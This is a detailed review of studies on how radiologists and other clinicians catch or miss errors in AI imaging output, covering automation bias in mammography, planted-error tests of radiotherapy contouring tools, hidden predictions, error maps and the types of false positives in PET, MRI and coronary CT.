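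Some screening programmes avoid the problem by keeping the first readings independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but it provides no evidence about radiologists who see the software's marks from the start.

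Averages can also hide how readers perform in the few cases where the software is wrong. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% without its prompts and 39% with them. The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions in mammography tested false categories.

### When the suggested category is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The researchers had simulated the system so they could control when it was wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

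The table gives the share of mammograms each group put in the correct category. The figures for years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Average experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
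| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers imply that inexperienced readers corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 20.3% of the right ones, so on this measure they could barely tell good suggestions from bad. The measure slightly understates their ability because it gives no credit to a reader who rejected a wrong category but then chose another wrong one. Very experienced readers were more selective, correcting 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and departing from 17.7% of the right ones.

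Even very experienced readers added little overall. At these rates, they would get about 71% of the 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% from accepting every suggestion. Inexperienced readers would get about 62%, which is worse than not reviewing the suggestions at all.

The closest equivalent to a false positive in this experiment is a suggested category that was too high. Dratsch and colleagues scored how far readers leaned towards these suggestions, and the averages were 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Experience helped with this kind of error in particular.

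The fall from 80% to 20% may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it could also include the benefit of right ones. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no measure of unaided accuracy that would separate the two. Choosing a BI-RADS category is partly a matter of judgement, and radiologists working alone would have got some of these mammograms wrong. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, for example, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20.

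Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems make in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The error rate does affect how many patients bad suggestions would harm. If very experienced readers go wrong on 54.5% of incorrect suggestions, they make about 16 such mistakes per 100 mammograms when the software errs 30% of the time, but fewer than two when it errs 3% of the time.

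That calculation assumes that readers are equally easy to mislead in both cases, which may not be true. Someone who sees an error in every third or fourth mammogram has good reason to become suspicious, so errors might be more likely to fool readers when they are rarer. Dratsch and colleagues used only one error rate, so their data can't settle this. To test it, an experiment would have to vary the number of errors while keeping the mammograms the same.

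Radiologists who use good software in hospitals will usually see a long run of correct suggestions before a bad one. The researchers created similar conditions by starting with 10 correct suggestions, although critics complain that this primed the radiologists to trust the software. Gaube and colleagues' experiment shows whether people follow wrong advice without such a run.

The strongest objection for this report is that a category is harder to check than a contour. A radiologist can reject a mark on a healthy kidney by recognising the kidney, but to check a BI-RADS category or a pathology diagnosis, an expert has to repeat the original task. Sánchez suggests this may help explain why AI does well in tasks where it highlights a region that people can inspect.

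RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* includes pictures of the interface Dratsch and colleagues' readers used, which show a heat map over the mammogram that could be turned off. Having a region to inspect was therefore not enough to protect the readers. But a heat map doesn't show which category is right, and no reader in this experiment saw the same error both as a category and as a plain outline. The results show that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but they can't be used to predict how many false contours a radiologist would accept.

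### Advice from a person and advice from a machine

Gaube and colleagues tested whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from a computer. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to review eight chest X-rays online. Each case came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told one group of participants that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced radiologist.

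Each participant received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones. The order was random, with no initial run of correct advice, so some participants could see a wrong diagnosis in their first case. They still followed much of the inaccurate advice. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The initial run of correct suggestions therefore can't fully explain the results of the mammography experiment, although Gaube and colleagues told participants that the source performed as well as experts.

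The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. Radiologists who say they distrust AI can therefore still follow its mistakes.

Individuals varied widely. About 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% rejected neither, which leaves 44% who rejected one. Radiologists as a group therefore rejected about half of the wrong advice. The same calculation gives 38% for the other physicians.

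Those figures overstate how well participants did, because on cases with wrong advice Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement as a correct answer, even if the participant's own diagnosis was also wrong. Other parts of the set-up may have made participants do worse than they would at work. The survey asked whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, which may invite agreement, and they took part online for entry into a raffle. The study also had no group without advice, so it isn't clear how many participants would have made the same mistakes alone.

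Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. On both, clinicians performed much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. Wrong advice may do the most damage in cases clinicians already find difficult, which are also the cases where a hospital most needs their review to work.

### How radiologists weigh AI against their own judgement

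Dratsch and Gaube both planted the errors, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used a real algorithm's predictions, including its actual mistakes. In the experiment, 227 paid professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes on why the patient needed the X-ray. The AI gave a probability for each of several diseases.

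The researchers scored the participants and the AI against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants by that standard. Yet radiologists did not perform better on average when they were given the AI's predictions, though they did when they were given the clinical history. The benefit from clinical history supports the optimists' claim that clinicians can make good use of information the software lacks.

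The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident but did harm when it was uncertain. They also made confident radiologists less accurate, while helping those who were unsure. More information can't make a perfect reasoner do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

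Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit the data best. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the second mistake works. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If two pieces of evidence are independent, then

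odds after = odds before × strength of own evidence × strength of AI evidence.

Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The AI flags pneumonia, and its flag is also three times as common in patients who have the disease. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. But if the flag was based only on the same shadow, it adds no information and the chance is still 25%.

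Giving the AI less weight reduces the mistake but doesn't remove it. If the radiologist multiplies by the square root of three, the estimate is about 37%, which is still too high. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that AI predictions would still help if radiologists only underweighted them. The harm arises because radiologists also count the same evidence twice.

On average, these radiologists relied on the AI too little, rather than too much as the usual account of automation bias would suggest. The lung pathologists who rejected hundreds of correct suggestions did the same. Following a wrong suggestion is also not always a sign of bad judgement. If the software is more accurate than the reader, and the reader can't tell which suggestions are wrong, the reader will be right most often by following all of them, even though this means repeating all of the software's errors.

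The strongest form of the sceptical view is therefore that clinicians have trouble telling the software's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. Warning them to distrust the software would help only if they rejected more of its errors without also rejecting too many of its correct findings. The experiments give little reason to expect a general warning to have that effect.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should handle each case, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases were best handled by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. This result depends on the mistakes radiologists made when combining the AI's evidence with their own. If they learned to combine the two correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist working with the AI.

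## The case for designing and testing the review step

Endoscopists ignore almost all the false boxes AI shows them, while radiologists often accept a wrong mammogram category from it. On the engineering view, the correction rate depends on the reviewer, the screen and the task together, and it can change when any of them changes. The layout of a form, telling readers that a mark came from AI, or giving staff feedback on their editing might affect how often they correct errors.

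If that is right, a hospital can't rely on a correction rate from a study of another product. It has to test its own review step, preferably before any patient depends on it, and redesign the step if reviewers miss too many errors. Expertise still matters, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, and a poor result may be due to the screen's design rather than the clinicians' ability. Researchers can test this view by changing only the screen and checking whether the same kind of clinician catches more errors.

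### What official guidance asks for

The Royal College of Radiologists takes a similar position. It regards reviewing a contour as a different skill from drawing one, and it wants departments to train clinicians for it and reserve time for it in their job plans. Reviewers should get more time for structures that the software is known to draw badly. The College also suggests checklists, a second reviewer, and an automatic comparison between the software's contour and the version the clinician approved. If the two are identical in patient after patient, the software may be excellent, or clinicians may not be checking its contours.

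The College recommends that a department test a product on at least 20 local patients for each treatment protocol before starting to use it. Some of these patients should be unusual, such as people with metal implants or previous surgery. The department then decides which patients to exclude and gives reviewers a list of the software's common errors.

Twenty patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the software makes a certain serious mistake in one patient in 50, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 patients is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The College recognises this problem and relies on day-to-day visual checking to catch rare failures. Reviewers therefore have the difficult job of spotting mistakes they may never have seen before.

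A test on 20 ordinary patients also reveals little about the reviewers, because they can show that they catch errors only if the cases contain some. The College mentions deliberately introducing errors as one way to measure bias, but does not include this in its lists of mandatory and optimal tests. A department could therefore follow the guidance closely and still not know its correction rate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It does not specify what share of errors those people must catch. A company could add an edit button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether users would notice a false contour.

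### Hazard testing in radiotherapy

Researchers can find out what reviewers catch by planting errors and observing the review. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* with the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that draws contours and plans radiotherapy. Its developers intend it for low-resource regions. Staff must approve information at several steps before the tool produces a plan.

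The researchers began with a list of ways the process could fail and picked those that had happened at least once, would affect the radiation dose, and could be simulated. Participants watched a training video, then reviewed a set of patients over a video call. They believed they were judging how easy the tool was to use, and nobody told them to expect errors.

| Review step | Reviewers | Planted errors caught |
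|---|---|---|
| Prescription form, original layout | 4 trainee oncologists | 6 of 8 |
| Prescription form, new layout | 5 different trainees | 10 of 10 |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | 13 of 15 |
| Contours, first attempt | 1 physicist | 1 of 2 |
| Contours, after a restart | 3 physicists | 0 of 3 |

The trainees had to compare each patient's prescription with a form in the tool. All four noticed a wrong dose, but two missed an error in the choice of lymph nodes to treat. The form listed the nodes in a dense block, and the trainees complained that this made mistakes easy to overlook. The researchers paused the test and separated the left side of the neck from the right on the form. Five new trainees then reviewed the same ten patients, and all five caught both errors.

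The engineering view predicts this result, but the test included only nine trainees. If the new layout made no difference and two of the nine would have missed the lymph node error anyway, both would have ended up in the group of four using the original layout about one time in six. The evidence for the redesign is stronger than that figure suggests, because the trainees had identified the problem before anyone fixed it. Nealon and colleagues still planned to collect more feedback before using the form with patients.

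Four of the five therapists caught every error in the CT scans. The fifth named all the errors aloud and clearly understood the danger, but got distracted and approved the scans anyway. More anatomical knowledge would not have prevented this, but a screen that made it harder to approve a scan after spotting a problem might have.

The contour test had the worst results, and what happened was more complicated than the abstract implies. The first physicist reviewed ten patients. In one, the researchers had deleted ten slices from the outline of the area to treat for cervical cancer, leaving gaps visible to anyone scrolling through the scan. In another, they had deleted one side of the treatment outline on every slice. The tool was supposed to warn reviewers about large edits like these, but a bug made it report that nobody had edited the contours. The physicist caught one of the two errors.

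The researchers then fixed the bug and started again with three other physicists, five patients and only the error with missing slices. All three physicists missed it. The abstract reports that physicists detected none of the errors, which is true of the restarted test but leaves out the first physicist's success. Three misses are also weak evidence about physicists in general. Even if physicists caught half of such errors, there would be a one in eight chance that all three missed it.

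The physicists' explanations are more informative than the score. Besides checking the contours, they had to upload files and match structure names, and they tended to see approval as a chore that moved the patient along. The contours appeared in a long PDF instead of their usual planning software. They were also reluctant to question contours that a doctor had presumably approved, because drawing treatment areas was not their job. A hospital would have been wrong to count their approval as a second check.

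Nealon and colleagues concluded that this step should not count as a check on contours, and that oncologists must review them thoroughly before approving the final plan. Oncologists have the right training for the job, but the researchers had not yet tested whether they would catch the same errors. The researchers had also dropped the half-deleted outline from the test after the first physicist explained that physicists would not normally judge it. The test therefore gave no good measurement of wrong treatment outlines, the hazard with the highest risk score on their list. They planned to include this error in a later test of the whole process.

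Asking the reviewers how they had done would not have revealed these weaknesses. The distracted therapist, the first physicist and one of the trainees who missed the lymph node error all rated their confidence at 5 out of 5, while the two trainees who caught every error each rated theirs at 4.

### Planted errors in a working product

*OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole and Wong, 2025) describes a similar test of software that hospital staff were developing into a medical device. The software, also called OSAIRIS, outlines the organs that radiotherapy should spare in the head and neck and in the male pelvis. In a "mystery shopping" experiment, the researchers inserted errors into its contours and checked whether clinicians removed them while editing.

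The clinicians removed 72% of the errors in the head and neck and 81% of those in the pelvis. They did much better than the physicists but still left more than a quarter of the head and neck errors in place. The researchers also found that the software's outlines anchored the clinicians' edits, apparently more strongly for some organs than for others.

A department can use figures like these to decide whether review is good enough. For example, if OSAIRIS made a serious head and neck error in 5% of patients, and clinicians removed 72% of such errors, 1.4% of patients would go on to treatment planning with the error uncorrected. The department could compare that with the rate of serious errors when people draw the contours themselves. The calculation assumes that clinicians catch real errors about as often as planted ones. Planted errors might be more obvious and, like the wrong categories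 in Dratsch's mammography experiment, frequent enough to make reviewers unusually suspicious.

The test also helps departments interpret time savings. OSAIRIS saved clinicians 30 minutes (67%) per head and neck patient and 5 minutes (36%) per pelvic patient. The head and neck figures imply that contouring took about 45 minutes by hand and 15 minutes with the software. A clinician who approved every contour without looking would save even more time, so a department should not judge a product by the time it saves unless it also knows what reviewers miss.

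Asking clinicians whether the contours look good doesn't solve this problem. In a study by Constantinou and colleagues, clinicians who didn't know who or what had drawn the contours rated the best human ones no higher than the software's. That is encouraging about the software's typical output. But a reviewer may score typical contours fairly and still miss the occasional bad one, so departments need to test for that separately.

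### Hiding doubtful predictions

If clinicians have trouble telling good predictions from bad ones, developers could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. When engineers estimate its benefits, they often assume that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as if the software did not exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

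Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was contributing: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). They also chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions or none.

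Every participant assessed three patients alone and then six with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see every prediction. For the other 134, they replaced some predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They picked these predictions by hand, knowing the correct answers, and the 28 they picked, out of 135, were right only 10% of the time on average. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so this was close to a best case for the method.

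The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions covered by those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The bad predictions harmed clinicians' decisions mostly by causing false positives, and hiding those predictions eliminated the added false positives. This recovered eight of the ten percentage points that clinicians had lost in diagnosis, but only five of the twelve lost in treatment. Clinicians working alone failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time, compared with 42% when the software withheld its prediction. This increase was statistically significant, while the increase in missed diagnoses could be chance.

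Clinicians were therefore more reluctant to diagnose or treat the condition whose prediction was missing than they were without the software. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition. Participants had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this, but that may not have been enough. Alternatively, the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily and seemed to be a sufficient explanation.

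Tiredness or practice may explain some of the difference, because the cases without AI always came first. The clinicians were also answering an online survey rather than treating patients. In an exploratory analysis, wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants but by only 6 among doctors, so doctors had less to gain from having them hidden.

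The result suggests a risk for segmentation, although the participants did not review any contours. If the software hides a doubtful tumour outline, the radiologist sees unmarked tissue, which looks just like tissue the software classified as healthy. A message such as "not assessed" would distinguish the two. But Jabbour's participants got an explicit message and still missed more treatments, so a developer would need to test the wording.

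### Highlighting likely errors

Developers can instead keep every mark and highlight the places where the software is most likely to be wrong. The simplest way is to highlight the voxels where it is least certain. However, Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, found that uncertainty often failed to match error, even in models built to estimate their own uncertainty. Training a model to be uncertain where it made mistakes improved the match.

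Software tends to be uncertain along the edges of a structure, where small errors are common and usually harmless, but it can be very confident about a false tumour in the middle of a healthy organ. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) measured this problem on images of skin lesions. Highlighting the most uncertain 10% of each image covered only 21% of the wrong pixels away from the edge, while a second network trained to predict errors covered 53%.

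The researchers needed realistic mistakes to train the second network, but segmentation software makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. They therefore divided the images into five parts, trained a model on four and ran it on the fifth, and repeated this until every image had a mask from a model that had not been trained on it. They compared these masks with the reference outlines to find the wrong pixels. The second network learned to estimate the risk of an error at each pixel from the image, the software's score, the mask and the distance to the mask's edge.

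The researchers then had to decide how high the risk must be before the screen highlights a pixel. They wanted to leave no more than 20% of the wrong pixels unhighlighted. A single threshold for the whole image could meet that target mostly by highlighting pixels near the software's outline, because nearly four-fifths of the wrong pixels in the skin images were within five pixels of it. When they tried a single threshold, it left 32% of the more distant errors unhighlighted in the skin images and 36% in a set of breast ultrasound images. A reviewer who only follows the outline would miss these errors.

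They solved this by setting one threshold for the band around the outline and another for everywhere else. To choose each threshold, they used a fresh set of images with reference outlines and kept those with at least one error in the region concerned. For any possible threshold, let L₁ be the share of wrong pixels left unhighlighted in the first image, L₂ the share in the second, and so on up to Lₙ. They chose the threshold that highlights the least while satisfying

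(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20.

The extra 1 in the numerator acts like one more image in which the map misses every error. This safety margin shrinks as the number of images grows. For example, 49 of the ultrasound images had distant errors, so the L values could add up to at most 0.20 × 50 − 1 = 9. The average share of errors left unhighlighted in those 49 images had to be at most 18.4%, rather than 20%.

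This procedure, called conformal risk control, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If new images come from the same population as the ones used to set the threshold, then among those with errors in a region, the map will leave at most 20% of the wrong pixels unhighlighted on average. This holds even if the second network is bad at finding errors, because the threshold will drop until the map highlights enough of the image. When the researchers substituted a much simpler network, the map met its targets but highlighted 17.8% of each skin image instead of 11.4%.

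The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It covers the average image, so the map can miss most of the errors in a particular patient.
- It also averages over many possible sets of images for choosing the threshold. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the skin images, 41% of the thresholds for distant errors missed more than 20% on the test images.
- It may fail at a new hospital. On skin images from another source, the old thresholds left 26% of distant errors unhighlighted. Resetting them with 100 images from that source reduced the average to 19%.
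- It counts pixels rather than tumours, so a map can meet the target and still miss a small tumour altogether.

Separate thresholds reduced the share of distant errors left unhighlighted from 32% to 19% on the skin images and from 36% to 21% on ultrasound. The map highlighted at least a tenth of the area in 83% of the larger false-positive regions on the skin images and in 80% of those on ultrasound. It did worse when the segmentation software was confidently wrong. In one case, the software marked a compact false area far from the real lesion, and the map highlighted only the rim of that area.

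The map also raises many false alarms. It highlighted 11% of the average skin image and 20% of the average ultrasound image, and in both sets about 78% of the highlighted area was correctly segmented. In one in 20 ultrasound images, it highlighted more than 38% of the image. Reviewers might start to ignore it, as some endoscopists may do with polyp detectors that raise frequent false alarms. Paul and colleagues did not test the map with reviewers, and they say they can't tell whether it would make review faster or lead to more corrections.

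### How people use the error maps

In *MISeg-Agent*, An, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested error maps with people, though apparently not with clinicians. Their system looks for missing and excess areas in a CT segmentation. For each one, it proposes a click that tells a second program to add or remove tissue. It then tries out the click and shows the result to the user, who decides whether to accept it.

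Testing the clicks matters because a correction can make a mask worse. Applying every proposed click automatically lowered the average Dice score over 120 scans from 0.93 to 0.70. When a person chose among tested suggestions, the final masks averaged 0.938. People who started from the same masks and used the same number of clicks, but had no help finding errors, reached 0.898.

Part of that gain may come from preventing damage rather than finding more errors, since a single click can make the program redraw parts that were already right. The study also had only three users: a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student, and an undergraduate who knew little about medical images. They rejected about two-thirds of the suggestions they decided on, so they were not approving whatever the system proposed.

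The reviewers confirmed reviewing only 2,129 of 92,160 slices, or 2.3%. An error map saves time by letting reviewers skip most of a scan, but they then depend on the map to find errors in the part they skip. An and colleagues found that the system became less reliable as the remaining errors got smaller. A mask may still contain errors when the system makes no suggestions, so a reviewer who stops when the suggestions run out could be making an omission error.

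Clinicians may also dislike working this way. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, watched a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch cancer centre check organ contours in the head and neck. The clinicians first went through neighbouring slices in order, as they usually did. They then used a tool that ranked the slices by the software's uncertainty, the planned radiation dose and the likely extent of the errors, and were supposed to start with the highest-ranked slices.

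Both found this tiring and confusing. They lost their sense of the organ's three-dimensional shape when jumping around the scan, and the oncologist said it was not logical. The technologist kept returning to checking slices in order, while the oncologist ended up following the ranking backwards.

Neither of them trusted the error scores much, and they gave far more weight to the radiation dose, which they already understood. The researchers had calculated the error scores by comparing the contours with the reference outlines, so the scores were as accurate as such scores could be. They did not reveal this because they wanted to avoid overreliance. Even a perfect error detector does not help clinicians if they have no reason to trust its results.

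Two people can't represent clinicians in general, and one of them saw the same patient twice by mistake. The researchers therefore also simulated the review of 42 patients, using published estimates of how long clinicians take to inspect a slice.

| Simulated review of six organs | Average time | Errors seen |
|---|---|---|
| Every slice in order | 1,036 seconds | 100% |
| Only slices with errors, no time lost by jumping | 855 seconds | 100% |
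| Only slices with errors, 4 extra seconds per slice | 1,233 seconds | 100% |
| Only slices with a high dose, no time lost by jumping | 659 seconds | 68% |
| Only slices with a high dose, 4 extra seconds per slice | 1,031 seconds | 68% |

Even a perfect detector would save only 17% of the review time, and it would add 19% if jumping between slices took an extra four seconds per slice. Selecting slices by dose saves more time, but the reviewer never sees almost a third of the errors. Some of those errors may be harmless, such as a misplaced edge in an area that receives little radiation. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues warn that a hospital would have to be sure of this before letting reviewers skip those slices. They suggest showing clinicians groups of neighbouring slices, which might make the jumps less disorienting.

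The amount of detail matters too. Mody, who also worked on the Dutch study, warns that a map showing uncertainty for every pixel may overload clinicians, while a single score for a whole slice or organ may not help them decide what to change. Finding the best level of detail takes a test with clinicians, because the mathematical measures that engineers use to evaluate these maps can't determine it.

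### Explanations and independent first readings

Another common proposal is for the software to explain its answer. A reviewer who saw that the software had based a diagnosis of pneumonia on the edge of a rib would have good reason to reject the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues describe the evidence on explanations as mixed, citing their own 2023 randomised trial among other work, and warn that explanations can lead people to trust faulty software. The radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram categories in Dratsch's experiment had a heat map available.

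Explanations may help even less in segmentation. A contour already shows which area the software has marked, so a heat map over the same area adds little. A reviewer would benefit more from knowing why the software marked a bright spot as a tumour rather than a healing wound, which a heat map can't show.

A more drastic change is to have clinicians form their own opinion before they see the software's output, as some breast screening programmes already do. This should reduce anchoring. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that someone who has contoured a scan by hand may judge the software's contours differently from someone who saw them first.

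An independent reading takes little time when the clinician only has to decide whether a mammogram looks suspicious. For contours, it can cancel the software's main benefit, which is saving time. The OSAIRIS figures imply that a head and neck case takes about 45 minutes to draw by hand, and a clinician who draws everything first will save none of that time. The clinician also still has to decide what to do when their contour and the software's disagree, and could count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did.

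A department could limit independent contouring to structures where an error would do the most harm, or to a random sample of patients. With a random sample, it could also compare the contours clinicians drew from scratch with the ones they edited, to measure how much the software's outlines influenced theirs. No trial like Jabbour's supports either compromise, so a department that adopted one would need to plant some errors and see whether its reviewers caught more of them.

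## Which false positives do anatomy and pathology expose?

Reviewers' chances of catching a false positive also depend on what the software has marked. A radiologist needs only a basic knowledge of anatomy to reject a brain tumour outlined in the skull, but may need a biopsy to reject a swollen lymph node. The table sorts false positives by what a reviewer needs in order to reject them. Its last examples come from coronary CT, which shows the arteries that supply the heart and any calcium deposits or narrowings in them.

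| What the software marked | PET | Brain MRI | Coronary CT | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place where the disease can't be | Tracer that leaked at the injection site | The skull | Fat around the heart | Basic anatomy |
| Normal tissue that looks diseased | Bowel, brown fat | Naturally bright nerve fibres | The edge of a beating heart | Knowledge of how normal tissue looks on that scan |
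| A different disease | A healing rib fracture | Scarring around an old stroke | A calcified heart valve | Pathology, patient history, other images |
| Something the scan can't settle | An unexplained lymph node | A 3 mm bright spot | A narrowing hidden by calcium | Biopsy, follow-up or another test |

False positives further down the table are generally harder to reject, though not always. A calcified heart valve is a real disease, but a reviewer can reject the mark just by seeing that the calcium is not in an artery.

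### What software mistakes for disease

In *Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC*, Heimer, Dexl and colleagues (2025) ran the winning program from a tumour segmentation contest on PET scans of 306 people with lung cancer. Two specialists compared its marks with a reference standard that took account of the hospital cancer team's decisions. The program found 95.8% of the tumours, but it also marked 196 apparent distant metastases that the specialists judged to be something else.

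Of those 196, 58 were normal uptake, mostly in the gut, the urinary tract and brown fat, which burns energy to keep the body warm. Another 70 had benign causes, including wear in bones and joints (39). The other 68 involved a different disease or injury, including broken ribs (15) and lung inflammation (14).

Some of the errors were absurd, such as marking one patient's entire liver because of a mistake in adjusting the scan for body weight. Others would be hard to dismiss from the scan alone. By a rough count, 38 of the 196 errors were unexplained lymph nodes, colon polyps, or spots in the prostate, thyroid, liver or salivary glands that a doctor might well want to test further. A reviewer should delete a colon polyp from a map of lung cancer but still report it.

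The program was also inconsistent. Two patients had extensive brown fat in the usual places, but the program marked some of it in one patient and none in the other. The Royal College of Radiologists wants reviewers to have a list of the software's common errors. Because of this inconsistency, reviewers can learn from such a list which errors to look for, but not when they will occur.

If nobody had corrected the marks, 88 of the 306 patients would have been assigned too advanced a cancer stage. For 66 of them, the error was large enough to affect treatment under the researchers' simplified rules. Heimer and colleagues expect doctors would normally correct most such errors when they meet to discuss the patient. That is plausible, but the study sorted the errors afterward and did not test whether clinicians would catch them.

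In coronary CT, many false positives are real calcium that lies outside the coronary arteries. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of fully automated deep-learning-based coronary artery calcium scoring*, tested software on 851 chest scans that were not synchronised with the heartbeat. The software put 11 patients in too high a risk category. Blurring from the heart's motion caused six of these errors, artificially sharpened edges caused two, and calcium in the aorta or a heart valve caused three. *Validation of deep learning-based fully automated coronary artery calcium scoring* examined the largest disagreements between software and human scores in scans of cancer patients, and 11 of the 14 false positives or overestimates came from calcium in the aorta or heart valves. A reviewer can reject these false positives by checking which structure the calcium is in, without knowing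 much about the disease.

### Errors that the scan can't settle

An expert can know what is obscuring an image and still be unable to see past it. Dense calcium looks larger on CT than it is, so it can make an open artery seem blocked. *Deep Learning Optimizes the Diagnostic Performance of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked CT readings of heavily calcified arteries against invasive angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries and inject dye. The study counted an artery as seriously narrowed if it had lost at least half its width.

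Two radiologists with 7 and 15 years of experience read the CT scans. Where calcium covered at least three-quarters of the artery's circumference, their specificity was 12%, meaning they reported a serious narrowing at 88% of the sites that did not have one. The researchers' software had a specificity of 39%. A radiologist reviewing the software's results might therefore add false positives that the software had avoided, though the study did not test this.

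Experienced readers can also make the same mistakes as junior ones. In *Optimization of workflow for detection of brain metastases at 3T*, a junior and an experienced reader looked for brain metastases on one type of MRI. The junior reader made 28 false positives and the experienced reader made 27, with 26 in common. Seven of the junior reader's errors and 10 of the experienced reader's were blood vessels that the scan should have darkened. In one example, a second type of MRI made it easier to see that the spot was a vessel, which suggests that better images would have helped these readers more than extra years of practice.

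Some marks counted as false positives are real tumours. In *Automated Brain Metastases Segmentation With a Deep Dive Into False-positive Detection*, Ziyaee, Cardenas and Yeboa (2023) reviewed their software's false positives. Nine per cent were tumours that radiologists had not reported at first and that later scans confirmed. Another 54% were known metastases that doctors had deliberately left out of the treatment outlines, mostly because the patient was receiving whole-brain radiation. Only about 37% might have been false.

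Small tumours cause most of this uncertainty. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression*, two neuroradiologists searched the same scans without AI, and 74 of the 353 tumours were found by only one of them. These 74 tumours were typically 3 mm across, and 12 of them later grew. The neuroradiologists might have agreed more often if software had pointed to each spot. Still, a reviewer who deletes a 3 mm mark may be deleting a tumour. If the reference standard also lacks that tumour, the deletion will count as a successful correction.

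### Planted errors on lymphoma scans

Frood, Willaime and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, tested whether PET readers can reject marks on normal tissue. Nine readers at three British centres examined 15 scans of people with lymphoma, a cancer that often starts in the lymph nodes. They first reported the scans in their usual way, then six weeks later reported them again in a different order, with outlines that appeared to come from AI.

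In fact, a radiologist had prepared the outlines and a more experienced specialist had checked them. The outlines were correct on five scans. The researchers had added false regions on another five and left out some of the disease on the last five, without telling the readers.

The false regions covered brown fat, tonsils, and the bowel of a patient taking metformin, a diabetes drug that makes the bowel take up more tracer. People who report PET scans learn to recognise all three. Some correctly outlined scans also showed these features, so readers could not treat bright brown fat as a sign that the outlines were wrong.

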